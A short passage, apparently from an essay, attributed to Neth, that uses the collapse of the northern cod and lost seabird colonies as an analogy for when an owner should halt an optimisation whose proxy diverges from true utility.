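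Neth adds that even a timely warning may not reveal the cause. True utility can fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's actions while the optimisation is still doing some good. Scientists still disagree about how much fishing and cold water each contributed to the destruction of the northern cod. An owner who stops fishing after every bad year will give up a lot of fish unnecessarily, but she may act too late if she waits for proof. If the stock is depleted, she could reduce the catch while she investigates, since the spared fish can still grow and she can land many of them later if the alarm was false.

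The choice is harder for omitted attributes such as the seabirds, because stopping the fleet won't bring the birds back if the owner learns of the loss only after the last colony has gone.
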